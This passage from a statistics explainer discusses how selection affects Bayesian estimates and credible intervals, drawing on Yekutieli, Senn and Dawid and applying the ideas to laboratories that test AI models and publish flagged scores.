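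The difference is whether selection removes students or only scores. Weak students are rare in the professor's class because most were not admitted, while in the teacher's class they are as common as in the whole population.

A laboratory that tests 40 different models once each and publishes the flagged scores is in the professor's position, and a correct prior needs no adjustment. If it instead tests one model repeatedly until a run is flagged, and publishes only that run, it is in the teacher's position. With the narrower prior above, correcting for this selection lowers the estimate for a published score of 24 from 19% to about 14%. If the laboratory also disclosed the earlier scores, readers could include them in the posterior and would not need the correction.

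Credible intervals need a correct prior even in the professor's case. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 effects, most of them close to zero, and selected 932 with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With the true prior, 95% credible intervals contained 95.3% of the selected effects. They contained only 65.4% with a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely and makes the intervals identical to unadjusted confidence intervals. FCR-adjusted intervals, which use no prior, contained 95.4%.

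Coverage can also be good on average but poor for particular runs. *Optimal post-selection inference for sparse signals* (2018) gives an example in which 90% credible intervals contain the truth less than half the time for very strong signals. In AI testing, those signals might come from the most capable models, whose estimated scores the prior would pull too far towards the average.

Senn (2013) explains in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* why the Bayesian answer seems to ignore selection. Stating a complete prior is equivalent to having seen the true values of a vast number of similar treatments. The scores of nine rival treatments add almost nothing to that much information, so it hardly matters that the reported treatment was the best of ten. Analysts rarely know that much. Senn suggests a hierarchical model, which treats the prior's mean as uncertain, so that low scores elsewhere in the group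 lower the estimate for the best treatment.

In a comment on Senn's article, Dawid warns that selecting a quantity after seeing the data can make the result far more sensitive to the prior. With the run of 35 successes, for example, the narrow prior gives an interval that includes the 20% line and the wide prior gives one that excludes it, so a laboratory that chose its prior after seeing the score could support either conclusion.
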